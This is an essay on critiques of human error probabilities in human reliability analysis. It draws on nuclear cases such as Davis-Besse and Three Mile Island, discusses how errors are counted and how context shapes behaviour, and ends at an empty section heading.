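# Critiques of context-free error probabilities, from human reliability to AI components

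## What is a human error probability, and what do its critics object to?

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of a risk assessment that identifies human failures and estimates their probability. It began in American nuclear weapons work in the 1950s and 1960s, and the nuclear power industry later made it routine. Its main product is the human error probability (HEP), the estimated probability that a person or crew fails at a defined task when the task has to be done. Analysts commonly estimate an HEP by taking a standard figure for the type of task and adjusting it for conditions such as stress or lack of time.

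Since the early 1980s, several psychologists and safety researchers, including Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and Sidney Dekker, have argued that the standard figure has no clear meaning. They say that what people do depends on the situation, and that "error" is a judgment somebody makes afterwards. Risk analysts have disputed some of this and accepted much of it. The argument also applies outside control rooms, because engineers assign failure rates to software and AI components, whose behaviour likewise depends on their inputs.

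### Why a reactor risk model needs a number for people

In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission judged reactor designs by whether they could survive a fixed set of "credible" accidents. *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis* (Forester, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) recounts how doubts about this approach grew. Several small failures in a row might be more likely than the single failure that the rules assumed, and some "incredible" event outside the set might be more likely and worse than the events inside it. The Commission responded with the Reactor Safety Study (1975), the first large-scale probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). A PRA is a model that combines the probabilities of component and human failures into the probability of an accident.

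Analysts do much of the work with an event tree, which starts from an initiating event, such as a broken coolant pipe, and branches wherever something has to work for the plant to stay safe. Each branch point has two outcomes, success and failure, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities along a path to get the probability of its end state. Analysts can usually determine the failure probability of a pump or a relay from engineering knowledge alone (Boring, 2012, *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*). When a branch point is an operator's action, the calculation must include the probability that the operator fails.

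Some invented figures show how much an HEP can change a risk estimate. Suppose that a certain pipe break happens once in a hundred years, that automatic cooling then fails once in a thousand demands, and that the crew has 30 minutes to start a backup pump by hand. If crews fail at this one time in a thousand, this sequence leads to damage about once in a hundred million years. If they fail one time in fifty, it does so about once in five million. An analyst who distrusts both figures can't avoid choosing a probability by leaving the crew out of the tree. Doing so sets the probability of failure to zero if the analyst assumes that the pump always gets started, or to one if the analyst assumes that the crew never starts it. This is the most practical argument for having HEPs, and it does not depend on any theory of why people fail.

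"The crew does not start the pump within 30 minutes" is a human failure event, a failure that the analyst defines in advance by its effect on the plant. The definition does not include what the crew was thinking. The same branch covers operators who misread a gauge, argue too long over the procedure, or wait on purpose because they expect the main pump to recover. Leaving out the reasons allows analysts to put a human action in the same tree as a valve.

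Human actions enter a PRA at different points. Maintenance staff can disable equipment long before an accident, as at Three Mile Island in 1979, where workers had tagged out pumps that should have been available. People can also set off an accident themselves, though analysts usually include such cases in the overall frequency of initiating events, which they take from experience. Most PRAs concentrate on what operators do once an accident is under way. Observations are scarcest there, "thankfully" so in Boring's word, and analysts have often had to rely on expert judgement.

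### From nominal rate to HEP

Alan Swain presented the first formal HRA method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), at a symposium in 1962, and its definitive handbook followed in 1983. The field calls THERP and its close relatives the first generation of methods, which adjust a nominal rate by factors. The nominal rate, or base rate, is the failure probability that a method assigns to a task before any adjustment for conditions. Boring puts typical values for skilled actions between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The analyst then adjusts the rate using performance-shaping factors, which are conditions such as the time available or the quality of the procedures. Depending on the method, the analyst considers between one and about 50 such factors.

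In its general form the calculation is short:

HEP = nominal rate × multiplier for factor 1 × multiplier for factor 2 × … and so on for every factor.

If the analyst judges a condition ordinary, its multiplier is 1 and the error rate does not change. A bad condition gets a multiplier above 1, and a good one may get a multiplier below 1. Boring and Blackman describe this procedure for SPAR-H, a simplified method developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. SPAR-H has eight factors and separate nominal error rates for thinking and for acting.

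For the crew with the backup pump, starting the pump is an action, with a nominal rate of 0.001. The analyst judges that the time is barely adequate, which multiplies the rate by 10, and that stress is high, which multiplies it by 2. Everything else is ordinary. The HEP is then 0.001 × 10 × 2 = 0.02, or one failure in fifty.

Analysts who work this way do think conditions matter. The official report on the method, *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method*, presents the factors as its means of accounting for context. But context enters only through the multipliers. The starting value of 0.001 is set by the type of task and stays the same for any plant, crew or time of day.

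Another method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), makes the underlying premise explicit. J.C. Williams proposed it in 1985, and *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) gives its general principle as "for each task in life there is a basic probability of failure". HEART has nine generic types of task, each with a nominal probability of failure, and 38 "error producing conditions", each with a maximum multiplier that the analyst scales down when the condition applies only in part. The maximum is about 17 for unfamiliarity with the task and about 1.2 for ill health.

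Bell and Williams tried to check these numbers. They searched some 25,000 papers and other sources for experiments that varied one of the conditions and recorded errors, and 180 papers met their standard. They concluded that 32 of the 38 conditions could stand, revised six and added two. This is weaker support than it sounds, because they called a condition "fit for purpose" whether they found new evidence for it or merely found none against it. These conclusions also concern the multipliers, not the nominal rates. For the nominal rates, they reported that the task types looked well supported but that the spread of values around them needed more scrutiny.

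Still, Bell and Williams argue in defense of the multipliers that each one pools many studies, so analysts can apply it with confidence across situations and are not tied to one task, context or person. Boring notes that in the field's early years, human factors researchers collected data to improve particular designs, so anyone who wanted to predict errors elsewhere had to use those data outside their original setting. Critics consider it a mistake to carry a rate from one context to another, but risk analysts see no other way to predict errors, since no one will observe a thousand crews going through the same rare accident.

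### The critics

The Three Mile Island accident brought human error to public attention, and in 1983 NATO's science committee sponsored a conference on it in Bellagio, Italy. Hollnagel's position paper for the conference questioned whether human error existed as a phenomenon. According to *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of how the concept has changed, he asked researchers to study decisions and actions in a way that accounts for performance variability, the ordinary variation in how people do their work. Woods also submitted a paper, which called on researchers to look beyond the error to the design that had induced it.

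The next challenge came from inside risk analysis, when Ed Dougherty, who worked on nuclear PRAs, published an editorial in 1990 calling for a second generation of methods. Three years later, in *Context and human reliability analysis*, Dougherty (1993) complained that hardly anyone had listened and criticized the methods in use. Analysts using THERP break a task into subtasks and give each a probability, but they have no objective rule for when to stop dividing, so what each probability applies to is never clearly defined. In the rival approach, analysts read the probability off a curve that plotted it against the time available, which they could do with almost no analysis of the situation.

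Dougherty's main illustration was an incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators did not follow an emergency procedure that no plant had ever carried out, because they believed that another plan already in progress would make it unnecessary. That plan worked, and the utility later rewrote the procedure to match what they had done, while the regulator, on Dougherty's account, shut the plant for 14 months over the violation. He judged that the operators had made no error and had chosen the best action available, though a hazardous one. "Context is everything", he concluded. He still considered quantification necessary, calling it both "a requisite and the bane" of the work, but he conceded that the contextual approach he favoured did not yet have a way to do it.

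In *Behind Human Error*, a report for the US military's ergonomics centre, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) denied that "human error" is a well-defined category of performance. They wrote that attributing an error to someone is "fundamentally a social and psychological process and not an objective, technical one", and that knowing the outcome biases it. They treated erroneous actions as symptoms of problems elsewhere and held that the same factors govern expertise and error. If they are right about attribution, an error count depends partly on the judgement of the people who compile it.

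The report is also candid about the critics' own position. In a parable, an operator enters the wrong number and a machine blows up. Enlightened observers move the blame from the operator to the managers and designers. When the managers and designers ask how anyone knows that the proposed fixes will be worth their cost, the observers hesitate. Risk analysts produce HEPs largely to answer that sort of question.

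In 1998 Hollnagel, who had doubted in 1983 that human error existed, published the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM). According to Boring, Hollnagel objected that the older methods left cognition out of their factors. The US regulator's ATHEANA, published in 2000, instead used context to distinguish new methods from old. *New methods for human reliability analysis* explains that this second generation of methods, which start from context and cognition, was developed because human actions in real accidents looked decidedly different from those in the analyses. The developers therefore devised ways to search for difficult contexts, including many that a PRA would not normally contain.

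Boring, who defends THERP, thinks the split between generations is untidy, and he has a point. Swain's handbook already discussed both cognition and context, and SPAR-H falls into one generation or the other depending on the criterion used. Forester and colleagues recall that in the early days of PRA an analyst would hand a list of human events to an HRA specialist, who assigned the probabilities, often in isolation from the rest of the team. They no longer regard that as good practice. They still expect the team to quantify the events, but only after it understands the accident scenario. The second-generation reformers were mostly trying to give the PRA a better probability.

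Proponents of the new view, which Dekker named and developed from about 2002, object instead to the old view that human error causes accidents in otherwise sound systems. They see error as a symptom of conditions in the system. In *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist*, Dekker describes error as a judgement made in hindsight about conduct that made sense to the worker at the time.

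The idea has roots in the Second World War. Read and colleagues describe how Alphonse Chapanis, a young psychologist with the US Army Air Force, investigated crash landings of the B-17 bomber. The switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and next to each other, and pilots busy with a landing were retracting the wheels by mistake. Chapanis put a small rubber wheel on one control and a wedge on the other. These "pilot errors" virtually disappeared after his work and that of the researchers who followed him. On the new view, the old accident figures reflected the design of the cockpit. An HRA analyst can answer that poor controls are a performance-shaping factor, here with a very large multiplier. Both accounts fit what happened, so cases like this one do not settle the dispute.

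Many new-view authors doubt that a probability of human error is worth having. Hollnagel now writes alongside them, so he is hard to classify as either a supporter or a critic of such probabilities. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2025) object that their discipline still treats performance variability as a liability to eliminate or control, and argue that its usual remedies can make the problem worse. Read and colleagues want safety researchers to use the whole system as the unit of analysis, which leaves little room for a failure rate for any one part.

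Critics outside this camp also distrust the numbers. In *Human Reliability Analysis*, a critique addressed to managers, French, Bedford and colleagues (2011) value HRA for finding weaknesses and improving a design, but consider its probabilities too poor to support the licensing decisions that regulators base on them. One reason they give is that early HRA treats the operator as just another component. They add that software reliability analysts have largely modelled human error in the same mechanistic way.

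Critics have raised three objections since Bellagio. The first is that whether an action counts as an error depends on a judgement somebody makes afterwards, so it is unclear what event the probability describes. The second is that the situation produces the behaviour, so there is no context-free rate for the multipliers to adjust. The third is that factor lists hide causes, because a score for stress or training records that a condition was present but not how it led the crew to act as they did.

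## Is "human error" an event that can be counted?

A human error probability is the number of times people failed at a task divided by the number of times they had to do it. An engineer can count both for a relay, which might receive 10,000 signals to close and stay open after three of them. Hollnagel, Woods and Dekker doubt that anyone can count human errors this way, because someone first has to decide which actions were errors. Dougherty separately objected to the denominator.

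### What goes in the numerator

In *The Emperor's New Clothes*, a 2001 conference paper, Hollnagel and the French aviation safety researcher René Amalberti pointed out that people use "human error" for the cause of an event ("human error brought the aircraft down"), for an action ("she turned the wrong switch") and for an outcome ("the error was an overfilled tank"). Dekker lists a fourth use, as a judgement on somebody's conduct. An analyst who adds up the errors in a set of incident reports may therefore be counting causes and outcomes together.

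Counting only actions helps, but Hollnagel and Amalberti divided actions into five classes. An action may be correct, or it may be wrong and then corrected, noticed but left alone, noticed too late to correct, or never noticed. A typist who hits the wrong key and immediately deletes the character has made one error for a researcher who logs keystrokes and none for someone who reads the finished text. Both counts are right for their own purposes, but two studies of the same typists could then report very different error rates while agreeing on what happened.

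Dekker's 2007 article *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners* adds two criticisms of the lists that observers use to classify errors. The first is that they are circular. The psychologist Robert Helmreich had named "flawed decision making" as a cause of error, and Dekker asks whether a flawed decision isn't already an error. The second is that the categories overlap. An observation scheme for airline cockpits separates "procedure errors" from "proficiency errors", which come from a lack of skill or practice, but a pilot who enters the wrong altitude in the flight computer could fit either category. These are fair criticisms of the lists, but they are less of a problem for counting errors. The altitude is wrong in either category, so a risk analyst who only needs to know how often pilots enter a wrong altitude can ignore the classification.

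### Error as a verdict after the fact

Woods and his co-authors make the more serious charge that people attribute errors in hindsight. After an accident, investigators know which of a hundred alarms mattered. They work back from the damage to an action that somebody could have done differently to prevent it, and call that action the error. If the same action ends harmlessly, nobody investigates, so it never enters the numerator of the error probability.

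At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators cut off the pumps that were injecting water into the reactor because an instrument showed the water level rising in the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the coolant under pressure. They believed that letting the tank fill completely was the worst thing they could do. But the reading was misleading, and coolant was escaping through a valve that had stuck open. Dougherty lists cutting off the pumps among four major errors in the accident. He also writes that one cannot fairly attribute it to the operators, since the whole industry was ignorant of the physics involved and had trained them for single failures. An analyst could record it as an error by the crew, by the people who trained them, or by nobody. Dougherty's definition of an error of commission, meaning a wrong action rather than a missing one, includes any action that is "inappropriate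 considering the situation in hindsight".

Dekker goes further than Woods, writing that "there is nothing inherently 'true' about the error at all". He argues that specialists develop a tool for seeing errors, agree on a vocabulary, train observers in it, and then mistake the resulting agreement for a fact about the world. He also objects when managers take higher error counts to mean less safety, a connection he calls "a folk model, at best". In *You Can't Count Errors*, a chapter of his guide to understanding human error, he attacks the belief that people cause a persistent 70 per cent of mishaps and that this figure shows how far there is to go to reach full safety. He credits Richard Cook with identifying this belief as a myth.

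Not all psychologists accept this. Dekker quotes James Reason and Alan Hobbs, who wrote in their guide to maintenance error that some colleagues deny that errors exist, but declined to pursue "that doubtful line of argument". Dekker takes their refusal as a sign that researchers are protecting their field's assumptions. It may be, but a mechanic who leaves a bolt out of an engine has left it out however observers describe it. Dekker's claim is much more plausible for actions that are wrong only by comparison with what a competent person would have done, because the observer has to supply that comparison.

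### Two observers with one list

Hollnagel and Amalberti tested how far observers agree. Three air traffic controllers each worked for an hour in a simulator with an unfamiliar interface, while two observers noted errors using the same list of error types. Afterwards the controllers were interviewed about the errors, and some of these turned out to have an explanation. (Dekker later described the study as a field test, but it took place in a simulator.)

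| Session | Errors noted by either observer | Noted by both | Explained away at interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 24 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 2 |

In the first session the controller carried out 50 actions. One observer noted 30 errors and the other 11, so the controller's error rate was 60 or 22 per cent, depending on the observer. They agreed on six errors. If each error was a separate action, that is no better than chance, because two people who marked 30 and 11 of the 50 actions at random would be expected to agree on six or seven. Over the three sessions the observers agreed on seven errors out of 79.

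Dekker describes psychologists and air traffic controllers who observed people at work and disagreed about their errors. The observers watched the work live and no accident followed, so knowledge of a bad outcome can't explain the disagreement. The psychologists attributed errors to memory or attention, while the controllers attributed them to the interface, the staffing or the time available. The people being watched said that some of the "errors" were deliberate steps to prevent a problem that the observers had not foreseen.

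A study of three people and three hours cannot give a general figure for how much observers disagree. The interface was unfamiliar, so the controllers probably fumbled more than usual and the observers had less idea of what normal work looked like. One bad list, or one badly matched pair of observers, could have produced the whole result. The interviews are not conclusive either, because a controller who explains an action afterwards is also speaking in hindsight and has a reason to make it sound intended. But the study can show that two observers with the same list may produce counts that have almost nothing in common. That is reason enough for anyone who publishes an error count to report how well the observers agreed.

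Low agreement between observers does not establish Dekker's stronger conclusion that there was no fact for them to get right. We would also expect low agreement from a vague list, and the usual remedy is to tighten the definitions and train the observers. Dekker anticipates this remedy and regards it as an evasion that uses more method to solve the problems of method. But researchers can test whether better definitions raise agreement, and for some tasks they surely would. Dekker also cites a magazine report that more than half of the errors observers saw airline crews make went unnoticed by the crews, and he treats this as the same result. It fits equally well with the last of Hollnagel and Amalberti's five classes, the wrong action that nobody notices. Errors of this kind, such as a pilot never noticing a wrong altitude, should worry passengers most.

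### Davis-Besse

The incident at the Davis-Besse plant on 9 June 1985 included two events that could be counted in the numerator of a human error probability. The steam generators, which normally carry heat away from the reactor, had lost their entire water supply. An operator went to a back panel to start the auxiliary supply by hand. None of the panel's ten buttons simply started the system. He pressed the top pair, for low steam pressure, when he needed a pair further down, for low water level. The control system reacted as if a steam pipe had broken, and it isolated the generators.

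Dougherty reports three views of this error. The regulator's investigators assumed that the operator had pressed the wrong buttons inadvertently and noted that the layout had contributed. Reason classified it as a slip, an action that does not go as intended. Dougherty thought it was more likely a mistaken decision, because the operator had to recognize the state of the plant to choose the right buttons and had never practised doing so. They disagreed only about the type of error, so anyone calculating an error probability would count it.

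The second candidate, the procedure that the crew did not follow, is harder. When the generators ran dry, the written procedure called for "feed and bleed", a last resort in which the crew pumps water into the reactor and lets it out through relief valves into the containment building. This cools the core but requires a large cleanup and a long shutdown. The assistant shift supervisor was trying to restore the normal cooling route with an electric pump. The shift supervisor, who was on the telephone to the operations superintendent, decided to wait for the assistant. The core had not reached a dangerous temperature, and the pump worked.

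The crew had not acted when the procedure required them to, but judging by the result, they had chosen well. Dougherty's table of incidents lists the delay as an omission, a violation and a success.

Dougherty's verdict that the crew made no error depends on the outcome just as much as the opposite verdict would have. If the electric pump had failed and the core had melted, the same delay would be one of the most famous errors in the history of nuclear power. Dougherty concedes this when he calls the action correct "in hindsight". The regulator's 14-month shutdown of the plant is weak evidence of how seriously it took the delay, because Dougherty attributes the shutdown to the violation in one place and in another to the whole incident, which included several equipment failures. The case still supports the critics, because competent people who agreed on nearly every detail of what the crew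 did could disagree about whether to count it as an error.

### What goes in the denominator

The title of Dekker's article comes from a parody of error counting. The United States had about 700,000 physicians, and medical error caused between 44,000 and 98,000 deaths a year, according to an official estimate. The country also had 80 million gun owners, who accounted for about 1,500 accidental deaths. Dekker divides deaths by people and finds that doctors are 7,500 times more likely than gun owners to kill someone by mistake. He used the upper estimate of deaths, but the lower one would still give a ratio of more than 3,000.

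Dekker calls the comparison between doctors and gun owners ridiculous "for many reasons" and means it as a joke about counting errors. Much of the absurdity, though, comes from the denominator. A doctor may treat thousands of patients a year, many of them already in danger, while a gun may stay in a cupboard. A fair comparison would divide by the number of opportunities to do harm, but nobody knows how to count those for gun owners, or even how to define one.

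Dougherty's complaint that THERP has no rule for when to stop dividing a task is a version of the same problem. Without such a rule, the method lacks a "reliability unit", his term for the piece of behaviour to which one probability belongs. A relay has such a unit, since each signal to close is one demand. Starting a backup pump could be one action or five (notice the alarm, find the page, find the switch, turn it, check the flow), and the analyst could divide each of those further.

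The choice matters if the rate stays the same while the steps multiply. When each of *n* steps has the same failure probability *p*, any one failure spoils the task and the steps are independent, the probability of failing the whole task is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.001, the same task has an HEP of 0.001 if it is written as one step, about 0.005 if written as five, and about 0.02 if written as twenty. Going from one step to twenty, with no change in the plant or the crew, raises the HEP twentyfold, as much as short time and high stress together did in the earlier example of the backup pump.

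The choice of unit does not affect the result if the analyst measures the error rate and applies it at the same level of detail. If 100 crews try to start the pump and two fail, the rate is 0.02 per task. An analyst who divides the task into twenty steps counts two failures in 2,000 steps, or 0.001 per step, and combining the twenty steps gives 0.02 again. The result does change when someone applies a figure measured per switch to a whole task, or the other way round. A handbook can guard against this by defining the action that each figure refers to, but it cannot ensure that another analyst's task divides into the same actions.

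Some work may have no natural divisions. Dekker notes that researchers who study how experts decide in real settings may see a continuous flow of assessment and adjustment where someone counting errors sees separate acts. Driving along a motorway is like this, and so is much of air traffic control. The first session of the simulator study was counted as 50 actions only because someone had decided where each action ended and the next began.

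### The reply: define the failure first

Risk analysts have a good answer to most of this because they don't count errors in the critics' sense. *Human Success* (Bye, 2024), a conference paper from the Halden research project in Norway, defines human error as the failure of a human failure event. The analyst defines that event and estimates its probability before any accident has happened, so there is no culprit and no outcome to bias the estimate. Bye treats this prediction as fundamentally different from an investigation, where the outcome is known and, he agrees, a search for errors easily turns into blame.

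An observer can score the crew with the backup pump using only a clock and an indicator light. The psychologist and the air traffic controller would agree on the score because neither has to judge the crew's reasoning. A wrong action that the crew corrects after ten minutes does not count as a failure, so the observer doesn't need to sort actions into the five classes. The denominator is the number of times the scenario reaches the point at which somebody has to start the pump, however many steps starting it takes.

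Bye proposes renaming human error, which shows how little blame is left in the idea. If the human error probability (HEP) is 0.1, the probability of human success is 0.9, so calculating one gives the other. A crew that needs more time than the accident allows will almost certainly fail. Analysts still call this human error, although the better question is whether the situation gave the crew any chance. Bye would therefore call the event a human success event. He admits that for the analysis of emergency actions this is "old wine in new bottles", and he would probably keep the term "human error probability", because 0.0001 is easier to discuss than 0.9999. The new name is meant mainly for outsiders, who do have trouble with the current one. Read and colleagues think that the simplicity of "human error" has helped specialists explain their work, but may also have had unintended consequences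 for safety and justice.

The reply defeats the claim that an HEP must rest on a judgement made in hindsight, because the analyst fixes a criterion that anyone can check. Such criteria are unusually easy to find for a reactor, where the goal is to keep the core cool, only a few systems can do it, and physics determines the deadline. The criterion has to come from the model of the plant, since Bye's own definition of a human failure event, "an event that involves human actions", does not supply one.

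### Where the success criterion is itself in dispute

Before the 1985 incident at Davis-Besse, an analyst could have defined crew failure in at least two ways: "the crew does not start feed and bleed when the procedure calls for it" or "the crew does not restore cooling by any means before the core is damaged". An observer could score both from the plant's records. The crew failed by the first definition and succeeded by the second. Defining failure in advance removes hindsight but does not settle what the crew was supposed to achieve. People who score the runs of AI systems face the same choice of definition.

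The second definition suits a PRA better, because a PRA estimates the probability of damage, and a crew that saves the core by an unapproved route has still prevented that damage. Dougherty distinguishes success in consequence from success in performance for this reason, and in his model of feed and bleed the operators "do not fail until the core melts". He adds that success depends on the goal, so a crew can fail to save the core but still succeed in keeping the radiation inside the building. PRA analysts can handle this because they treat core damage, the release of radioactivity and the resulting deaths as three separate levels of analysis, each with its own end point.

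An error probability can be biased if the criterion for failure in the data differs from the criterion for the event being modeled. Suppose an instructor in a training simulator fails any crew that starts feed and bleed later than the procedure requires. An analyst who uses those results as the probability of core damage will count a crew like the one at Davis-Besse as a case of core damage. Simulator results can also make failure look too unlikely. Dougherty notes that operators will never fail the regulator's examinations for "erring toward safety", so in a simulator they have every reason to start feed and bleed promptly. In a real plant they may hesitate, because the same decision means a long shutdown.

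The reply defends the event in the model better than it defends the nominal rate. That rate came from other people doing other tasks, and somebody also had to decide what to count as an error in those tasks. The critics' objection has little force if an experimenter fixed the criterion before the trials began. But if the rate came from incident reports or from observers with a checklist, all the doubts about the error count still apply, and an analyst cannot remove them by defining the new event carefully.

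Some disputes over what operators should do never lead to a consequence that would settle them. At the Ginna plant in 1982, a bubble of steam formed in the reactor vessel after a tube ruptured in a steam generator. The procedure was to stop the emergency injection of water, and the shift supervisor wanted to follow it. The technical support staff wanted to continue until the bubble collapsed, and the two sides argued for 17 minutes. Later analysis favoured the control room, but the bubble did collapse when the support staff got the injection restarted. The core survived either way, so the whole argument counts as a success under a criterion based on core damage, and that criterion can't be used to determine which side was making the mistake.

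Outside emergencies the criteria are harder to write down, as Bye acknowledges for maintenance. A worker may leave a valve in the wrong position or disable it by painting over it, and the possibilities are so open-ended that it may be "difficult to know when enough is enough". This is close to Dougherty's missing stopping rule, except that the analyst is now listing ways to fail instead of steps in a task. A criterion based on the result still works for a single valve, which either opens on demand or does not. But an analyst can assign probabilities only to failures that somebody has thought of, and before 1979 few people would have thought of a crew switching off a working safety system.

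Bye expects the difficulty to be greatest in highly automated plants, where operators will mostly monitor and may have few procedures or none. Where no steps are prescribed, an analyst cannot count omitted steps as errors. The analyst could define the event as "the operator does not detect that the automation has failed", but Bye warns that this risks blaming the operator for a machine fault. This definition also requires the analyst to decide in advance what a reasonable operator would notice, and how soon, in situations that the automation's designers did not foresee.

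## Does context adjust a base rate, or produce the behaviour?

An analyst who has defined a failure in advance, such as a backup pump not running after 30 minutes, still needs to estimate its probability. Multiplying a nominal rate by a factor for the conditions makes sense if people have an underlying tendency to fail at a task, which good conditions lower and bad conditions raise.

Hollnagel (2005), in *Human Reliability Assessment in Context*, argued that analysts who work this way are looking for the wrong quantity. He interpreted accident studies as showing that action failures are a function of the context, and that the "much sought for signal" is the variability of the context, not the HEP. A plant manager who agreed would spend less time asking how reliable the operators are and more time asking how often conditions at the plant make them likely to fail.

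Hollnagel traced the mistake to the origins of HRA, which began as an extension of risk models for equipment. Analysts naturally copied the structure of those models and assumed they could assign errors to individual actions, as they assigned failures to individual components. Hollnagel objected that human functions do not divide into parts the way technical functions do, and he expected that accepting this would change PRA as well as HRA.

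### Taking a task apart

An engineer can test a pump's motor and valve separately, then combine their failure rates, because each part does much the same job in the pump as it did on the test bench. An analyst using THERP treats the task of starting the pump in a similar way. Dougherty, drawing on Hollnagel's earlier work, describes the underlying assumption as a nearly one-to-one correspondence between the actions in a task and the reliability of the person doing it. He explains that the assumption is tempting because, once a task is over, an observer can list its actions in order, with action 203 following action 202, and the result looks like a list of parts, even though it may give no information about how likely the crew was to complete the task.

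One difficulty is that operators look ahead. After a large leak of coolant, the emergency pumps draw water from a storage tank. When the tank runs low, the crew has to switch the pumps to the water collected at the bottom of the containment building, and an alarm signals when to do so. An analyst who treats the switch as a separate task will start timing at the alarm. But the operators have known since the leak began that the tank's water is limited, and they are expecting the alarm. Dougherty argues that it is just as wrong to start timing at the leak as at the alarm.

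Another difficulty is that the parts may not be independent. In one simulator, the senior operator read out each instruction from the procedure, and a second operator was supposed to repeat it and then carry it out. Often, Dougherty reports, the second operator had already performed the step and was merely repeating the words. Suppose that each of them gets a step wrong once in a hundred times. An analyst who believes that each checks the other will multiply the two probabilities and get one failure in ten thousand. If only one of them is really deciding what to do, the figure is still one in a hundred. (He allows that this may happen only in simulators.)

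Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, makes a related complaint about how investigators use the record of an accident. After an airliner flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, investigators concluded that the crew had been hurrying. They cited, among other evidence, the captain's request that the first officer keep the speed up during the descent, and the four seconds the pilots took to accept a different runway about ten minutes later. Dekker replies that each of these fragments had its own background and reasons, and that the investigators took them from more than half an hour of flying and left out what happened in between. He adds that people at work seldom face a choice between two clear alternatives, and that what looks afterwards like a decision to continue may not have been a decision.

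This last point doesn't undermine the event tree, whose forks separate outcomes rather than choices. The pump is either running at 30 minutes or it isn't, even if nobody in the control room ever felt they were choosing.

The rest of the argument does count against building an HEP out of subtasks, but the contrast with machines is less sharp than Hollnagel makes it. Two pumps can fail together because the same mechanic serviced both, and risk analysts have long had methods for such common causes. THERP also models dependence between operators, although Dougherty suspects it gives too much credit for the mere presence of extra people. Analysts who cannot divide a task can instead estimate how often crews fail at the whole task. The decomposition argument is a good reason to measure larger units of work, but it does not show that those units have no failure rate.

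### Doing what makes sense at the time

The critics' main explanation of why context should matter so much is Dekker's local rationality principle, that people do what makes sense to them at the time, given what they know, want and are attending to. The idea has reached regulators, and the Canada Energy Regulator's *Local Rationality* defines it in almost the same terms, adding the resources people believe they have at that moment.

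Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, describes a VIP jet that pitched violently during its descent, killing seven passengers who were not wearing seatbelts. The pilots had ignored a warning light for the system that controls pitch, and prosecutors charged them. But the aircraft had flown normally for months with the fault present and the light on, and the cockpit had no checklist for that light. An analyst might look up how often pilots fail to respond to a warning light and find a small number, but in this cockpit the chance that a pilot would ignore it was probably close to one.

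The principle fits decisions better than slips. The B-17 pilots who retracted their wheels after landing meant to move the flaps, so retracting the wheels did not make sense to them even at the time. Paul Fitts and a colleague studied this kind of error and found, according to *Perspectives on Human Error*, that pilots misread instruments or used the wrong control relatively often because of the cockpit design, especially when they were busy. This finding supports the critics' view of context without any reference to the pilots' reasons. Risk analysts can also use it, because it describes how error rates differ between conditions.

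Local rationality is harder to apply before an accident than after one. An investigator can nearly always find some beliefs and goals that make an action look sensible, so the principle is hard to refute. To predict an action with it, an analyst has to know the person's beliefs and goals in advance.

Dougherty tried this for feed and bleed, the last-resort way of cooling the core that the crew at Davis-Besse put off using. The action is easy, so a table of rates by type of action would give a low probability of failure. But operators do not want to do it and doubt they will need to, because the plant has several other ways to remove heat. He wrote out their goals (keep the plant running, avoid a long shutdown, save the core, contain the radiation) and found where in the procedure avoiding a long shutdown conflicts with saving the core. Whether a crew hesitates there depends on how soon it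 expects normal cooling to return. The analysis is convincing, but he already knew from Davis-Besse which decision to examine.

The word "context" is also somewhat ambiguous. If it includes what the operators know, want and notice, then the claim that context produces behaviour means that the situation and the person produce it together, which no risk analyst would deny. If it covers only the plant and its surroundings, the claim is more interesting but less likely to be true, because two crews in the same situation can act differently.

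### What an average hides

The formula for total probability makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. Divide all the occasions on which a task arises into contexts that do not overlap. The overall probability of failure is then

P(failure) = Σ P(context) × P(failure given that context),

with the sum taken over every context. The second term is a conditional failure rate, the probability of failure given a stated context. The first describes how often each context occurs in actual use, and software engineers call the full set of these frequencies an operational profile.

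Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task arises in only two contexts. Crews fail once in a thousand attempts in the ordinary context and half the time in the rare one, perhaps because a gauge is misleading.

| Context | How often it occurs | Failure rate in that context | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.00099 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.00500 |
| Both | 1 | | 0.00599 |

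The overall probability of failure is about 0.006, and 83 per cent of the failures come from a context that crews meet once in a hundred times. If that context becomes twice as common, the total rises to about 0.011, even though the operators perform as well in each context as before.

By the same arithmetic, a safety budget would do the most good if spent on the rare context. Perfect training for ordinary conditions would eliminate every failure there but lower the total only to 0.005. Halving the frequency of the rare context would lower it to about 0.0035. Managers can also try to lower the conditional rate. *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?* gives the example of airlines that promise not to question any pilot who breaks off a landing, so that pilots have less reason to continue with a bad one.

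Dekker describes an accident in which a Boeing 747 tried to take off, as a typhoon approached, from a runway that was under construction. This runway ran close beside the correct one and still had the lights and markings of a working runway. Pilots had warned for years that the airport was "setting a trap for a dark and stormy night". Nobody knows how likely a crew was to choose the wrong runway under those conditions, but the chance must have been far higher than on a clear day. How often crews met such conditions depended on the weather and the airport authority. An analyst would have learned very little about the danger from even excellent records of ordinary take-offs.

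However, Hollnagel's advice is right only if conditional failure rates differ greatly between contexts. If crews in the rare context failed two times in a thousand instead of half the time, the overall probability would be 0.00101. Doubling the frequency of that context would raise it only to 0.00102, and an analyst could safely ignore context. Crew data are needed to determine which of the two cases real tasks resemble more.

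In the strongest version of the critics' view, a full enough description of the context leaves only one action that makes sense. Every conditional failure rate would then be either zero or one, and the 0.5 in the table would mean only that "misleading gauge" was too coarse a description. There would still be an overall probability of failure, equal to the frequency of contexts in which the action that looks sensible is the wrong one. A critic could fairly say that this probability describes the work as much as the worker, but a risk analyst could still use it in an event tree.

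### Four claims and what they rule out

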